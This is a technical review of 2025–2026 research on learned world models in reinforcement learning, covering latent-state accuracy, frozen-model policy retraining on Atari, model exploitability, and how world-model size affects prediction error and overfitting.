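In a second experiment, the team replaced the images with CartPole's five state variables, which they passed through a fixed network of up to three layers before giving them to the encoder. The network scrambled the variables but was invertible, so it lost no information. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but with two or three layers it failed and its LRC fell. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two. The model trained on images had an error of just over 1% and also failed. Small errors in the latent state evidently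 grow quickly over a rollout. An encoder can also fail to learn an accurate representation even when its input contains all the necessary information.

### New policies inside old models

Lu and colleagues studied Atari Pong, a harder visual problem with very simple rules. The agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins, so scores run from −21 to 21. The researchers reproduced DreamerV3 and four other agents (DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM), giving each 100,000 steps of real play. All five follow DreamerV3's cycle of playing the real game, updating the world model and training the policy on the model's predictions.

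The team then froze each world model and used it as a simulator for a policy that had learned in the real game and had never encountered the model. The policy chose an action based on each generated frame, and the model then generated the next one. Over rollouts of 512 steps, the ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. TWISTER's model produced impossible collisions between ball and paddle. The ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's model, and the paddle failed to respond to actions in STORM's. The same models produced visually consistent games when the agents' own policies chose the actions. Lu and colleagues present these failures as representative examples and don't report how often each one occurred.

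To measure the consequences, they froze each agent's final model, used it to train a new policy with the agent's usual learning method, and tested each new policy in 20 real games.

| Agent | Parameters in the world model | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 223.1 million | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 10.3 million | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 41.3 million | 17.7 | −13.3 |
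| Simulus | 16.8 million | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 11.8 million | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores about −20.7, so the new policies for DreamerV3 and STORM had learned nothing useful. The DreamerV3 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original agent was already losing most of its points. The experiment also used only one random seed per agent, so the size of each fall could change in a repeat.

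DreamerV3 has by far the largest model and one of the two worst results, but this isn't evidence that size makes a model worse, because the five agents also differ in architecture, loss and what they predict, any of which could matter more. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider didn't vary size within one architecture either. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with a larger version of the same agent having a more accurate model.

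Lu and colleagues repeated the retraining test on all 26 games of a standard benchmark. They left out DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. The new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The problem was widespread but not always severe. Simulus's score fell from 161.5 to 138.3 in Breakout, well within the variation between episodes, and from 31.6 to 30.8 in Freeway, but in Kangaroo it fell from 8,220 to zero.

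### Making the model draw the ball

As in Breakout, the ball is too small to matter much to an ordinary reconstruction loss. Lu and colleagues added a loss that applies only to the ball:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2.$$

Here $B$ is the set of the ball's pixels, $|B|$ is the number of pixels in that set, and $\hat{x}_i$ and $x_i$ are the predicted and true values of pixel $i$. The loss is zero when no ball is visible. An image-segmentation network found the ball in the training images. The team call the method Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization (CGSReg).

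Suppose the ball covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image and differs from the background by $c$. Erasing it adds $4c^2/4096$, or about $0.001c^2$, to the squared error averaged over the whole image, but it raises the new loss by the full $c^2$. Even with a weight of 0.01, the new loss makes the total penalty for erasing the ball about ten times as large.

To test the method, the team trained world models on one fixed recording of DIAMOND's games, with and without the extra loss. They then froze each model and trained the same kind of policy inside it, using only the model's generated images. Averaged over three seeds, scores in the real game rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21.0, perhaps because its main fault was that the paddle didn't respond to actions, which drawing the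 ball more accurately doesn't fix.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for each model and reported the one with the highest score. A bad choice of weight could do harm, as when DIAMOND scored −1.0 with a weight of 0.01 but −20.8 with a weight of 1. The choice of data could matter even more than the extra loss. Without the extra loss, Simulus's model scored −16.8 when trained on DIAMOND's games but 1.0 when trained on STORM's. The method also requires someone to know beforehand which object matters and to locate it in an image, which would be difficult for something like friction.

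### A model that is right near the current policy

A world model inside a learning agent only has to predict what happens when the current policy, or one slightly different from it, continues from situations the agent has recently met. It doesn't have to simulate the whole game well. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, the agent will try the same behaviour in the real game, fail, and add the failure to its training data, so the next update can correct the error. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might mainly generate extra data close to the agent's own experience.

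To test this, they froze the world models at different points in training and let everything else continue, including real play and policy learning. If an agent's success depends on continual updates, stopping them should lower its score, and stopping them earlier should lower it more. The table gives the final Pong scores after one and a half times the usual amount of training.

| Agent | Frozen at 50% of usual training | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
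|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The continual-updating explanation fits DreamerV3 well but fits DIAMOND and TWISTER only partly, since both did best when the team froze the model earliest. Simulus did better with a frozen model than with an unfrozen one, and STORM needed updates early in training but not late. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains only part of the gap between the agents and their models.

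After STORM's world model was frozen at the end of normal training, its existing policy continued to learn for half as long again and still scored 20.0 in Pong. A new policy trained from scratch in the same final model scored −21.0. So the model was good enough to maintain a policy that could already play Pong, but not to train one from scratch. The same contrast appears in weaker form for DIAMOND (11.4 for the existing policy and −9.6 for the new one), TWISTER (8.8 and −13.3) and Simulus (18.9 and −11.6).

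In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy for a five-against-five battle game entirely inside a learned model, then tested it in real games against the game's built-in opponent. The first version of the model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on the recordings used to train it, but 1.79 times the true number on games played by the new policy. Repeatedly retraining the model on the policy's latest games brought the predicted number within 16% of the true one and, with the policy's training method unchanged, raised the share of real games won by about nine percentage points.

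Retraining the model wasn't enough to keep the policy from deteriorating, however. In two runs with continual updates, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates. It was learning to avoid fights, which earned more reward in the model than in the real game. Reward in the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23), so it was almost no use for predicting these drops. Training became stable after Kieto removed the penalty for dying and added a penalty for moving too far from the policy with the best real results. The final policy won 70.2% of its games on one side of the map and none on the other, where the supplied opponent also never won when it played itself.

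The model still had errors that didn't show in the win rate. It reproduced only 17% of the real stuns, attacks that briefly stop an opponent from acting. The policy used a stun before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied opponent, and won mostly by attacking towers. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one author and one game, but the agent plausibly succeeded by relying on the parts of the game that its model represented well.

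### Policies and value networks that compensate

The other explanation is that an agent's policy and value networks make up for errors in its rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose this for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and suggest that both agents may also learn task-specific shortcuts. LeWorldModel has neither network, so its return depends on accurate rollouts. This would explain why it failed CartPole from images even though its LRC was higher than that of the agents that succeeded.

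This explanation fits TD-MPC2 best, because TD-MPC2 trains its value network on real rewards and uses it to evaluate everything beyond the end of a short rollout. If the value estimates are good, the agent can act well without predicting far ahead. The explanation fits DreamerV3 less well, because its actor learns from imagined rollouts. A more natural explanation for DreamerV3 is that its model is accurate near the current policy. DreamerV3's performance also fell the most when Lu and colleagues stopped updating the agents' models.

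A value network can contain a lot of information about how the environment works. In three versions of a four-room maze, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* reports recovering the dynamics almost perfectly from an agent's Q-values. One goal was enough when moves were deterministic, but it took 4 when wind sometimes moved the agent and 20 when the agent could be teleported. CartPole is deterministic, so even a value network trained on a single reward might hold much of what the explicit model lacks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider didn't test this by removing or damaging the networks, so it remains a hypothesis for these agents.

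### Learning to predict without using the predictions

A world model could also help an agent that never uses its rollouts. Training a network to predict what happens next forces its encoder to keep more information, and the policy can benefit from the better latent state even if the predictions are poor.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent called MR.Q. MR.Q is model-free, so it chooses actions without planning or imagined experience. But during training it also learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will end, and the losses from these predictions train its encoder.

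MR.Q matched or beat Newt, a recent agent with a world model, across ten groups of tasks. When both agents trained on 200 tasks at once, MR.Q led early (a normalised score of 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after two million steps), but they finished at about the same level. On 28 tasks held out of training, MR.Q started higher and still led after 200,000 steps of further learning, by 0.62 to 0.55.

The team also tested MR.Q without its encoder, feeding the raw state and task description directly to the policy and value networks. This simpler agent did worse than MR.Q in three of four groups of tasks, which suggests that the predictive losses help. But it matched or beat Newt in all four, so Newt may have lost to MR.Q for reasons unrelated to representation learning. The comparison between Newt and MR.Q is therefore only weak evidence that planning adds nothing.

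In a smaller experiment that is easier to interpret, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO, a standard model-free method, with and without predictive losses at four network sizes on a simulated two-legged runner and a simulated humanoid. Without the losses, larger networks brought little or no improvement, and on the runner they sometimes did worse than smaller ones. With the losses, PPO earned higher returns at every size. However, the researchers measured return, not the accuracy of the predictions. An agent could benefit from learning to predict and still have a model that would fail either of the tests above.

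### Does retraining test accuracy or robustness?

A low score in frozen-model retraining might mean that the world model is wrong almost everywhere, but it might also mean that the model is very accurate except for one error that yields high predicted reward. The original policy encountered the model's errors a few at a time, and real play corrected them. The new policy trains against a model that no longer changes, so it can find an error the original never encountered and exploit it for as long as training lasts.

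Suppose a model of Pong is perfect except when the paddle touches the top edge of the screen, where it wrongly predicts that every ball bounces back. A policy that plays normally scores 15 in both the model and the real game, while one that stays at the top scores 21 in the model and −21 in the real game. Training inside the model will eventually favour staying at the top.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $\mathcal{T}$, and $J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$ its expected return under the model's dynamics $\mathcal{T}'$. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

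$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi),$$

so that the model reverses their true order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Leaving aside cases where every policy earns the same return, a model can escape it only by ranking all the policies exactly as reality does. Being exploitable in this sense therefore tells us very little about how accurate a model is. The proof doesn't show that the reversals are large, or that a learning agent will find them, and the paper also derives a horizon within which the possible loss stays below a chosen limit.

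An experiment also supports the reply. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) made 18 copies of a published world model of a four-legged robot and trained each one a little further on data from a physics simulator. All 18 then predicted that simulator better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But when he trained walking policies inside the copies and tested them in the simulator, the policies from 13 copies failed, whereas those from the original had walked. Singh worked alone, with one robot, one gait and a simulator he had built himself, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems. Even so, whether a model produces working policies must depend on something besides its prediction error, at least at those horizons.

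STORM's results in other games also look like exploitation. Its new policies scored exactly zero in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800. A policy that had learned nothing should do about as well as random play, so this one had probably learned something that worked in the model but not in the game.

The reply doesn't work for the Pong models, though. The outside policy that Lu and colleagues used for their rollouts had never trained inside any of the models, so it couldn't have learned to exploit them, and the ball still vanished. Four of the five models also became better for training policies once they had to draw the ball more accurately, which suggests that prediction errors were at least part of the problem. The reply also doesn't apply to the CartPole results, because calculating LRC involves no new policy.

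## Whether greater size helps when experience is limited

RoboJEPA's prediction error fell as the model grew, but it learned from thousands of hours of robot video. Many reinforcement learning agents have far less data. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. A large network could memorise so little experience without learning how the game works, and might then predict new situations worse than a small one would.

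Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models of seven sizes on each of 26 Atari games, keeping the design and the amount of data the same. Greater size made the models less accurate in six games and more accurate in twelve.

### Seven sizes and 100,000 transitions

Kim's models are transformers with 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 96 layers. All have a width of 512, so the parameter count grows in proportion to depth, from about 6 million to 300 million. Kim deliberately kept the rest of the design plain. Earlier transformer world models for Atari differ in both size and method (STORM has two layers, TWM and IRIS have ten), so it is hard to tell whether a better score comes from a new idea or a better choice of size.

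An autoencoder first compresses each image into a latent state of 512 numbers. Kim trained one autoencoder on all 26 games, separately from the transformers. Each transformer takes up to 144 steps of latent states, actions and rewards as input and predicts the next latent state and the reward. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{z}_t, z_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{r}_t, r_t), \qquad \alpha = 10^{-5},$$

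where MSE is the mean squared error. The reward has almost no influence on this total. There are six reward categories (negative, zero or positive, each with or without the end of the episode), so a model that gave them equal odds would have a cross-entropy of $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$, which adds only 0.000018 to the loss. The loss on recordings held out of training, called the validation loss, is therefore essentially the error in predicting the next latent state.

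Models of every size predict the same latent states, so their errors are directly comparable, as with RoboJEPA. But each prediction starts from the real history and goes only one step ahead, so the validation loss doesn't measure drift over a rollout.

Kim collected the data with an expert policy for each game, trained beforehand for up to about 100 million steps of real play. At step $i$ of the recording, the player took a random action with probability

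$$p_i = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(1+i)}{5},$$

and otherwise followed the expert. This probability starts at 1, falls to 0.4 after a thousand steps and 0.2 after ten thousand, and is zero by the end. About 9% of all the actions are random. The expert's play takes the recording into the later stages of a game, and the random actions show the model what happens after a mistake.

The games fell into four groups:

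| Effect of adding layers on prediction error | Games |
|---|---|
| Error rose beyond a moderate depth | Alien, Amidar, Breakout, Gopher, Kangaroo, Ms. Pacman |
| Error rose at intermediate depths, then fell again | Pong, Qbert |
| Error kept falling | Assault, Asterix, Boxing, Chopper Command, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Hero, James Bond, Krull, Private Eye, Road Runner, Up'n Down |
| Error stopped falling at a small depth | Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Freeway, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Seaquest |

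Averaged over all 26 games, the error fell with depth up to 48 layers, but larger models were not more accurate on Amidar and Breakout.

### Overfitting and double descent

A network overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that don't recur elsewhere. In the maze game Amidar, for example, one of the enemies might happen to turn left every time it reaches a certain junction in the training data. A large network could memorize that fact. A smaller network has less room for such facts, so it has to rely more on rules that cover many junctions.

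In Amidar, training error was close to zero for every model with at least four layers. Validation error was lowest with 8 to 12 layers and rose with 24, 48 and 96. The higher validation error of the deepest models was therefore due to overfitting rather than a failure to train.

The traditional expectation is that validation error follows a U-shape as model size increases, because a small model can't represent the true pattern and a large one also fits the noise. But sometimes the error falls again as the model grows larger, which is called double descent. The peak in error tends to come near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly.

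Linear regression shows why this happens. Suppose one fits $p$ coefficients to $n$ measurements, the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the measurements contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. When many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, one chooses the smallest. The part of the test error that comes from fitting noise is then, on average,

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ for } p > n+1.$$

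With 100 measurements, this gives:

| Number of coefficients | Test error from noise, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

About 100 coefficients leave barely any choice in how to fit the measurements, and passing through all the noise usually takes very large coefficients. With 1,000, many exact fits are possible, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise thinly over all of them. Large neural networks also seem to tend towards simple fits, even though nobody explicitly chooses the fit for them.

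The total test error also includes whatever part of the true pattern the model misses, so the second descent doesn't have to end lower than the first and may not be worth reaching.

In Pong, validation error fell as depth increased from 2 to 8 layers and rose from 12 to 48, but the 96-layer model was the most accurate. If testing had stopped at 48 layers, Pong would have been grouped with Amidar. In Assault, a shooting game, the error fell with every increase in depth.

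Kim explains all the groups by where the threshold falls. On this account, even the smallest models are past it in Assault, the sweep crosses it in Pong, and Amidar is so complex that a 96-layer model hasn't reached it. If so, an even larger model might recover in Amidar, as larger models did in Pong.

This explanation conflicts with a later experiment on all the games together, in which Kim places the threshold where training loss is near zero. By that criterion, the Amidar models passed the threshold at four layers, and the 96-layer models passed it in every game. The measured errors are fairly reliable, since Kim averaged eight runs for each curve, but they don't show that Amidar's large models are too small. The simpler reading is that these models overfit.

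It is also hard to tell in advance which group a game will belong to. Kim suggests that this depends on how hard the next frame is to predict from two hours of play, rather than how hard the game is to win. Freeway is easy to predict because its cars move at constant speeds. Breakout is hard because the ball changes speed and a slight error in its angle soon puts it in the wrong place. Amidar, Alien and Ms. Pacman are hard because they have maze walls to learn and enemies that move independently. This explanation is plausible, but Kim came up with it after seeing the results, and at least one game, Bank Heist, does not fit it well. Bank Heist is also a maze game with pursuers, but small models were already good enough for it.

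### One model for all 26 games

Kim then trained five transformers, each on the recordings from all 26 games. The two smallest, with 8 layers and widths of 512 and 1,024, were too small to fit the training data. The other three had a width of 2,048 and 4, 8 or 24 layers (roughly 200 million, 400 million and 1.2 billion parameters). Among these three, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones, or about as accurate, in every game, including Amidar and Pong.

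Kim compared a 24-layer model trained jointly on 26 games with 24-layer specialists, each trained on one game. All had a width of 512, and the specialist had the lower error in all four games shown. The joint model has to divide its capacity among the 26 games. An engineer who cares about one game would therefore do better to train a specialist of the right size for it, although joint training makes the choice of size less risky.

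The joint models may have avoided overfitting partly because they had more data. The largest learned from 2.6 million transitions, so it had about 460 parameters per transition. A specialist reaches the same ratio at about 15 layers, and the Amidar specialists were still near their best at 12. If overfitting depends on this ratio, the largest joint model was just below the size at which one would expect it, and a model with 10 billion parameters might have overfitted.

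A smaller experiment suggests that more varied data also helps. Kim kept the total at 100,000 transitions and replaced half of the Amidar data with data from Assault. Models trained on Amidar alone got sharply worse between 12 and 24 layers. With the mixture, the error on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Mixing in Gopher, another game where large models overfit, delayed the rise much less. These results are preliminary, with only two pairs of games and four runs each, but they suggest that a team short of data for one task could train a larger model without overfitting by adding data from a suitable second task.

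### From prediction error to policies

A lower error one step ahead might not make a model any better for training a policy. Kim checked this with frozen-model retraining, using the same learning method and policy network that had produced the experts. Each new policy trained for as many steps as the expert had taken in the real game. Its score in the real game was then normalised:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{new policy's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert's score} - \text{random score}}.$$

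With the best specialist size for each game, the median was 0.770 and the mean was 0.749. In Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest, the new policies beat the experts whose play the models had learned from.

This is a much better outcome than Lu and colleagues found when they retrained policies inside the models of DreamerV3 and other agents on the same 26 games. The main reason is probably the data. Those agents gathered their own experience while learning from scratch, whereas Kim's recordings already contained expert play and recoveries from mistakes. The models in the two studies also differ in design, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

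Kim compared two model sizes in each of four games, with 16 trials of each size. The 12-layer model produced a better policy than the 48-layer one in Amidar and the 24-layer one in Qbert. In Demon Attack, where validation error falls as size increases, the 48-layer model beat the 24-layer one. In Kung Fu Master, where the error levels off early, policies from the 4-layer and 8-layer models did about equally well. Validation error had predicted the result in all four games.

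This evidence is useful because it connects a model's size, the accuracy of its predictions, and what a new policy can learn inside it, which most studies treat separately. It also gives an example of a model that was too big. The 48-layer Amidar model had four times as many parameters as the 12-layer one but was worse for training a policy.

None of these policies used the transformer's own reward predictions. Kim trained a separate network for each game to predict rewards and used it unchanged with every size of world model, so a difference between sizes must come from the predicted latent states. When choosing among versions of this network, Kim favoured precision, the share of predicted rewards that are real. A model that misses some rewards is a nuisance, but one that invents them gives the policy something false to pursue. The overall quality of the reward predictions is summarised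 by the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where recall is the share of real rewards that the network predicts. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 score of about 0.64.

Across the 26 games, the rank correlation between this score and the policy's normalised score was 0.414. Kim takes this as a sign that errors in reward held back some of the weaker policies. That may be true, but the correlation is moderate, and rare rewards could also explain it. When rewards are rare, the network has few examples to learn from and the policy has little to guide it, so they could both do badly without one causing the other.

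These choices make the experiment clean, but they limit what we can learn from it about reinforcement learning agents. The world models had limited data, but the experts who produced it had played for up to a thousand times as long. A larger agent that collected its own data might explore differently and get better or worse data. As with RoboJEPA, the encoder was the same at every size and learned nothing from reward. Because the reward predictor was separate, the results apply only to the latent dynamics and can't show whether reward accuracy and latent accuracy rise together as a model grows.

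### Size and easier latent states in a video model

Kim's study keeps the latent states fixed and varies only the transformer. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) varied both the latent states and the size of the model that predicts them. Scardecchia and Yang started from an image autoencoder and trained it further on robot videos, either to reconstruct the frames alone or also to make the next latent state easy to predict from the current one and the action. They then froze the encoder and trained a video world model on its latent states.

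In the main comparison, the extra objective cut the error in predicting the next latent state by about 80% relative to standard training. This is partly because the latent states carry less detail, so the error in the generated pixels is a more meaningful test. Compared with reconstruction alone using the same decoder, pixel error was about 12% lower on videos from unfamiliar robot set-ups and at the end of long rollouts, but about 2% higher on familiar videos over ordinary lengths.

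Scardecchia and Yang repeated the comparison with two sizes of world model, one with 12 blocks of width 384 and the other with 16 blocks of width 1,024. On unfamiliar videos, the easier latent states helped at both sizes. On familiar videos, their effect was mixed for the smaller model and harmful for the larger one. They also helped the larger model less over long rollouts.

One reason could be that a large model can learn awkward latent states well enough when the situation is familiar, so simplifying them helps less and the lost detail starts to matter. Longer training had a somewhat similar effect. Doubling the training length shrank the easier latent states' advantage in pixel error in long rollouts, but on unfamiliar videos the advantage grew. With ordinary latent states, the model's error fell from 0.0140 to 0.0121 on familiar videos but rose from 0.0320 to 0.0345 on unfamiliar ones.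 That rise is about the size of the uncertainty, so it only weakly suggests overfitting.

The comparison of sizes is also weak evidence, because it had one run per condition and depth changed along with width. It also measures how much a training objective helps at each size, not whether the wide model is better than the narrow one. Still, it suggests that the latent state that looks best with a small world model may not be best with a large one, and that the best choice may depend on whether the test uses familiar situations.

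### Enlarging DreamerV3

Agents that collect their own experience introduce complications that Kim's fixed recordings avoid. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (Zhao, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about NCRL, a method whose world model has 280 million parameters. The DreamerV3 usually used for simulated control tasks is much smaller, so the researchers also ran a version as large as their own model. The larger DreamerV3 did better than the usual one on Walker Run, where a two-legged figure has to run, but worse on Quadruped Walk, where a four-legged robot has to walk.

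This result is slightly at odds with the steady gains that Hafner and colleagues reported for DreamerV3 at six sizes, though both could be right. Zhao and colleagues note that larger models have helped mainly in harder domains, such as the survival game Crafter and three-dimensional mazes, and that the original DreamerV3 work used a small model for control. But their comparison covered only two tasks and measured only task performance, so it can't separate the world model's effect from the actor's.

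Results from NCRL suggest that a large model can be useful with little experience of a task if it has first been trained on plenty of other experience. The model was first trained on about 10 million recorded steps from six kinds of simulated robot, without any rewards. After 150,000 further steps on each new task, NCRL scored about as well as DreamerV3 and another standard agent did with 500,000 steps on some tasks and a million on others.

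Pretraining alone gave promising results on Walker Run, where the recordings covered many kinds of movement, but it didn't help much on several robot-arm tasks, where the recordings were narrower. As the agent practised a new task, its data came from a small set of situations, and the world model started to forget the rest. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by finding old recordings that began in a similar situation and continuing to train on them. They also let a policy copied from those recordings control the robot for part of some episodes, which took it to situations the model had already been trained on. Both changes increase the variety of the data, so they may help an online agent in a similar way to how the Assault recordings helped Kim's Amidar models. However, the researchers again compared returns, and didn't test the larger model for overfitting.

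### Loss of plasticity in multitask world models

Training an online agent on many games at once can cause a different failure, although it should help if variety protects large models. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained UniZero, a transformer-based relative of MuZero, on eight Atari games together. UniZero learns to predict the next latent state as well as the reward, value and policy. It learned Pong quickly and kept its skill, but its performance in Seaquest and Chopper Command improved at first and then collapsed.

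Two measurements changed at the same time as the collapse. The average length of the latent state vector, $\|z_t\|_2$, grew out of control. The share of dormant units in the transformer also rose sharply. For a layer $l$ with $N_l$ units whose activations are $h_i^l$, this share is

$$\text{dormant ratio} = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \mathbb{1}\left(|h_i^l| \leq \epsilon\right),$$

which counts the units whose output is close to zero. A network with 1,000 units in a layer and a dormant ratio of 0.4 is working with only 600 of them there, so its nominal size overstates what it can use. Pu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that the network loses its ability to learn from new data. They also found a fall in the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

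They attribute the collapse partly to conflict between games. All the games adjust the same weights, and an adjustment that helps one can harm another. Suppose two games have gradients $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ on a pair of shared weights. Training follows their sum, $(2, 1)$. A small step against this sum changes the second game's loss in proportion to

$$-(2, 1) \cdot (-1, 1) = 1,$$

so that loss goes up, while the first game's loss goes down. The game with the larger gradient wins. If an easy game like Pong dominates early, the features that Seaquest needs may never develop properly.

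Pu and colleagues tried five changes to the agent:

| Change | Result on the eight games |
|---|---|
| A learned label that identifies the game | Faster early progress on simple games, little lasting benefit |
| A vision transformer as the encoder | No significant difference |
| SimNorm, which limits the size of the latent state | No collapse, but lower final performance than the best design |
| Reweighting the gradients to reduce conflict | Inconsistent gains, and about 40% more time per training step |
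| A mixture of experts in the transformer | The largest and most consistent gain |

A mixture of experts replaces one large block of the network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them, so different games can train different weights. An approximate bound in the same work limits the expected conflict between two games in this part of the network to about $G\,U/(ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of experts the two games use, $U$ is the number they share, and $G$ is the greatest conflict within any single expert. The bound is about $G/4$ if each game uses two experts and they share one, and zero if they share none.

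The final design, ScaleZero, combines the experts with the vision transformer. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human play. One ScaleZero agent trained on all 26 games had a mean score of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for 26 separate UniZero agents and 0.31 for one UniZero agent trained on all the games. The separate agents still did better on the typical game, with a median of 0.21 compared with 0.16 for both ScaleZero and the single UniZero agent, so ScaleZero's higher mean came from some of the games.

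The researchers also added capacity during training. The agent stops practising a task once it has solved it. As training proceeds, the researchers freeze the existing weights and add small trainable matrices for the remaining tasks. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, while the 1,000-by-8 and 8-by-1,000 matrices whose product is added to it have 16,000 in total. On 18 control tasks, this method matched the performance of single-task agents with 71.5% of the interactions that ordinary ScaleZero needed.

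Kim's joint models became safer to enlarge when trained on 26 games, whereas UniZero broke down when trained on eight. The most likely reason is that Kim's data never changed and almost all the loss was on fixed latent states. UniZero's data changes as its policy improves, its encoder is still learning, and its value and policy targets keep changing. Kim also expects an agent gathering its own data to need some way to stay plastic. But Pu and colleagues didn't train the same UniZero at several sizes, so we don't know whether a larger one would collapse later or just have more dormant units. They also measured scores and internal health, but not how accurately the model predicted what happened next.

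### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train one online, reward-driven agent at several sizes and measure its return, reward accuracy and latent-state accuracy at each size. A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no such study, though one may exist.

Some work comes close to answering this question. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider made most of the necessary measurements, but at only one size per agent. Their DreamerV3 had a latent state of 1,536 numbers and their TD-MPC2 had one of 512, but the two agents differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of size. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) varied the size of the memory and hidden layers in a DreamerV3-style world model for a quadrotor drone. These choices had a moderate effect of about 20%, compared with less than 5% for the random seed. But it chose between models by how well they reconstructed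 held-out observations, which is a poor test of whether a model captures small objects like the ball in Pong. The Reacher experiment with P-learning varied the size of an agent's Q-network, but that agent had no latent dynamics to test.

DreamerV3 would be a good candidate for the full experiment because it already comes in six sizes. One could train each size on CartPole swing-up from images, with several random seeds, and save the models at regular intervals. All of them would then face the same test episodes, some with random actions and some with a competent policy. For each model, one would record:

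- the return in the real environment
- the error in predicted reward, with separate figures for steps where the reward is zero and steps where it isn't
- the error of probes for the positions and velocities of the cart and pole
- the LRC at several horizons
- the return of a new policy trained inside the frozen model

LRC alone would not be enough, because each model size would train its own encoder and the scores would not be directly comparable. One remedy is to apply the probes to the predicted latent states too. If a rollout puts the cart 20 centimetres from its true position, that error can be compared across sizes.

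Training every size a second time, on one shared recording, would also help. If the large agent were more accurate online but not on the shared data, its advantage would come from the experience it had collected. Repeating both the online and shared-data training with 100,000 steps and with a million would show whether the overfitting that Kim found in Amidar also happens when the encoder is learning.

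DreamerV3's usual setting enlarges all components together, so further runs should enlarge the encoder, the latent dynamics, and the actor and critic one at a time. Since DreamerV3 learns its latent states mainly by reconstructing images, the experiment also needs a version in which only reward and value train the encoder. That version would show whether a larger encoder retains more information about the environment when the loss doesn't require it to.

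The basic design has six sizes, five seeds, two sources of data and two ways of training the encoder, which makes 120 runs on one task. Varying the amount of data or enlarging the parts separately would add more. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained only 72 models, and the largest models here would be expensive, but a well-equipped laboratory could run the basic design.

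## How accurate reward prediction can coexist with a poor representation

A model trained only to predict reward can reduce its loss to zero while keeping very little information about the environment's state. A single number can be enough to predict the reward, even if the reward depends on many variables.

### Four variables and one reward

Suppose the state consists of four independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is half their sum:

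$$r = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4}{2}.$$

The reward also has variance 1, because each variable contributes 1/4. Let the latent state be the single number $z = r$. The reward head then only has to copy $z$ to predict the reward perfectly.

Now suppose a linear probe tries to recover $x_1$ from $z$. The share of the variance it can explain is

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{(1/2)^2}{1 \times 1} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

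The other three variables give the same result, so the latent state explains 25% of each.

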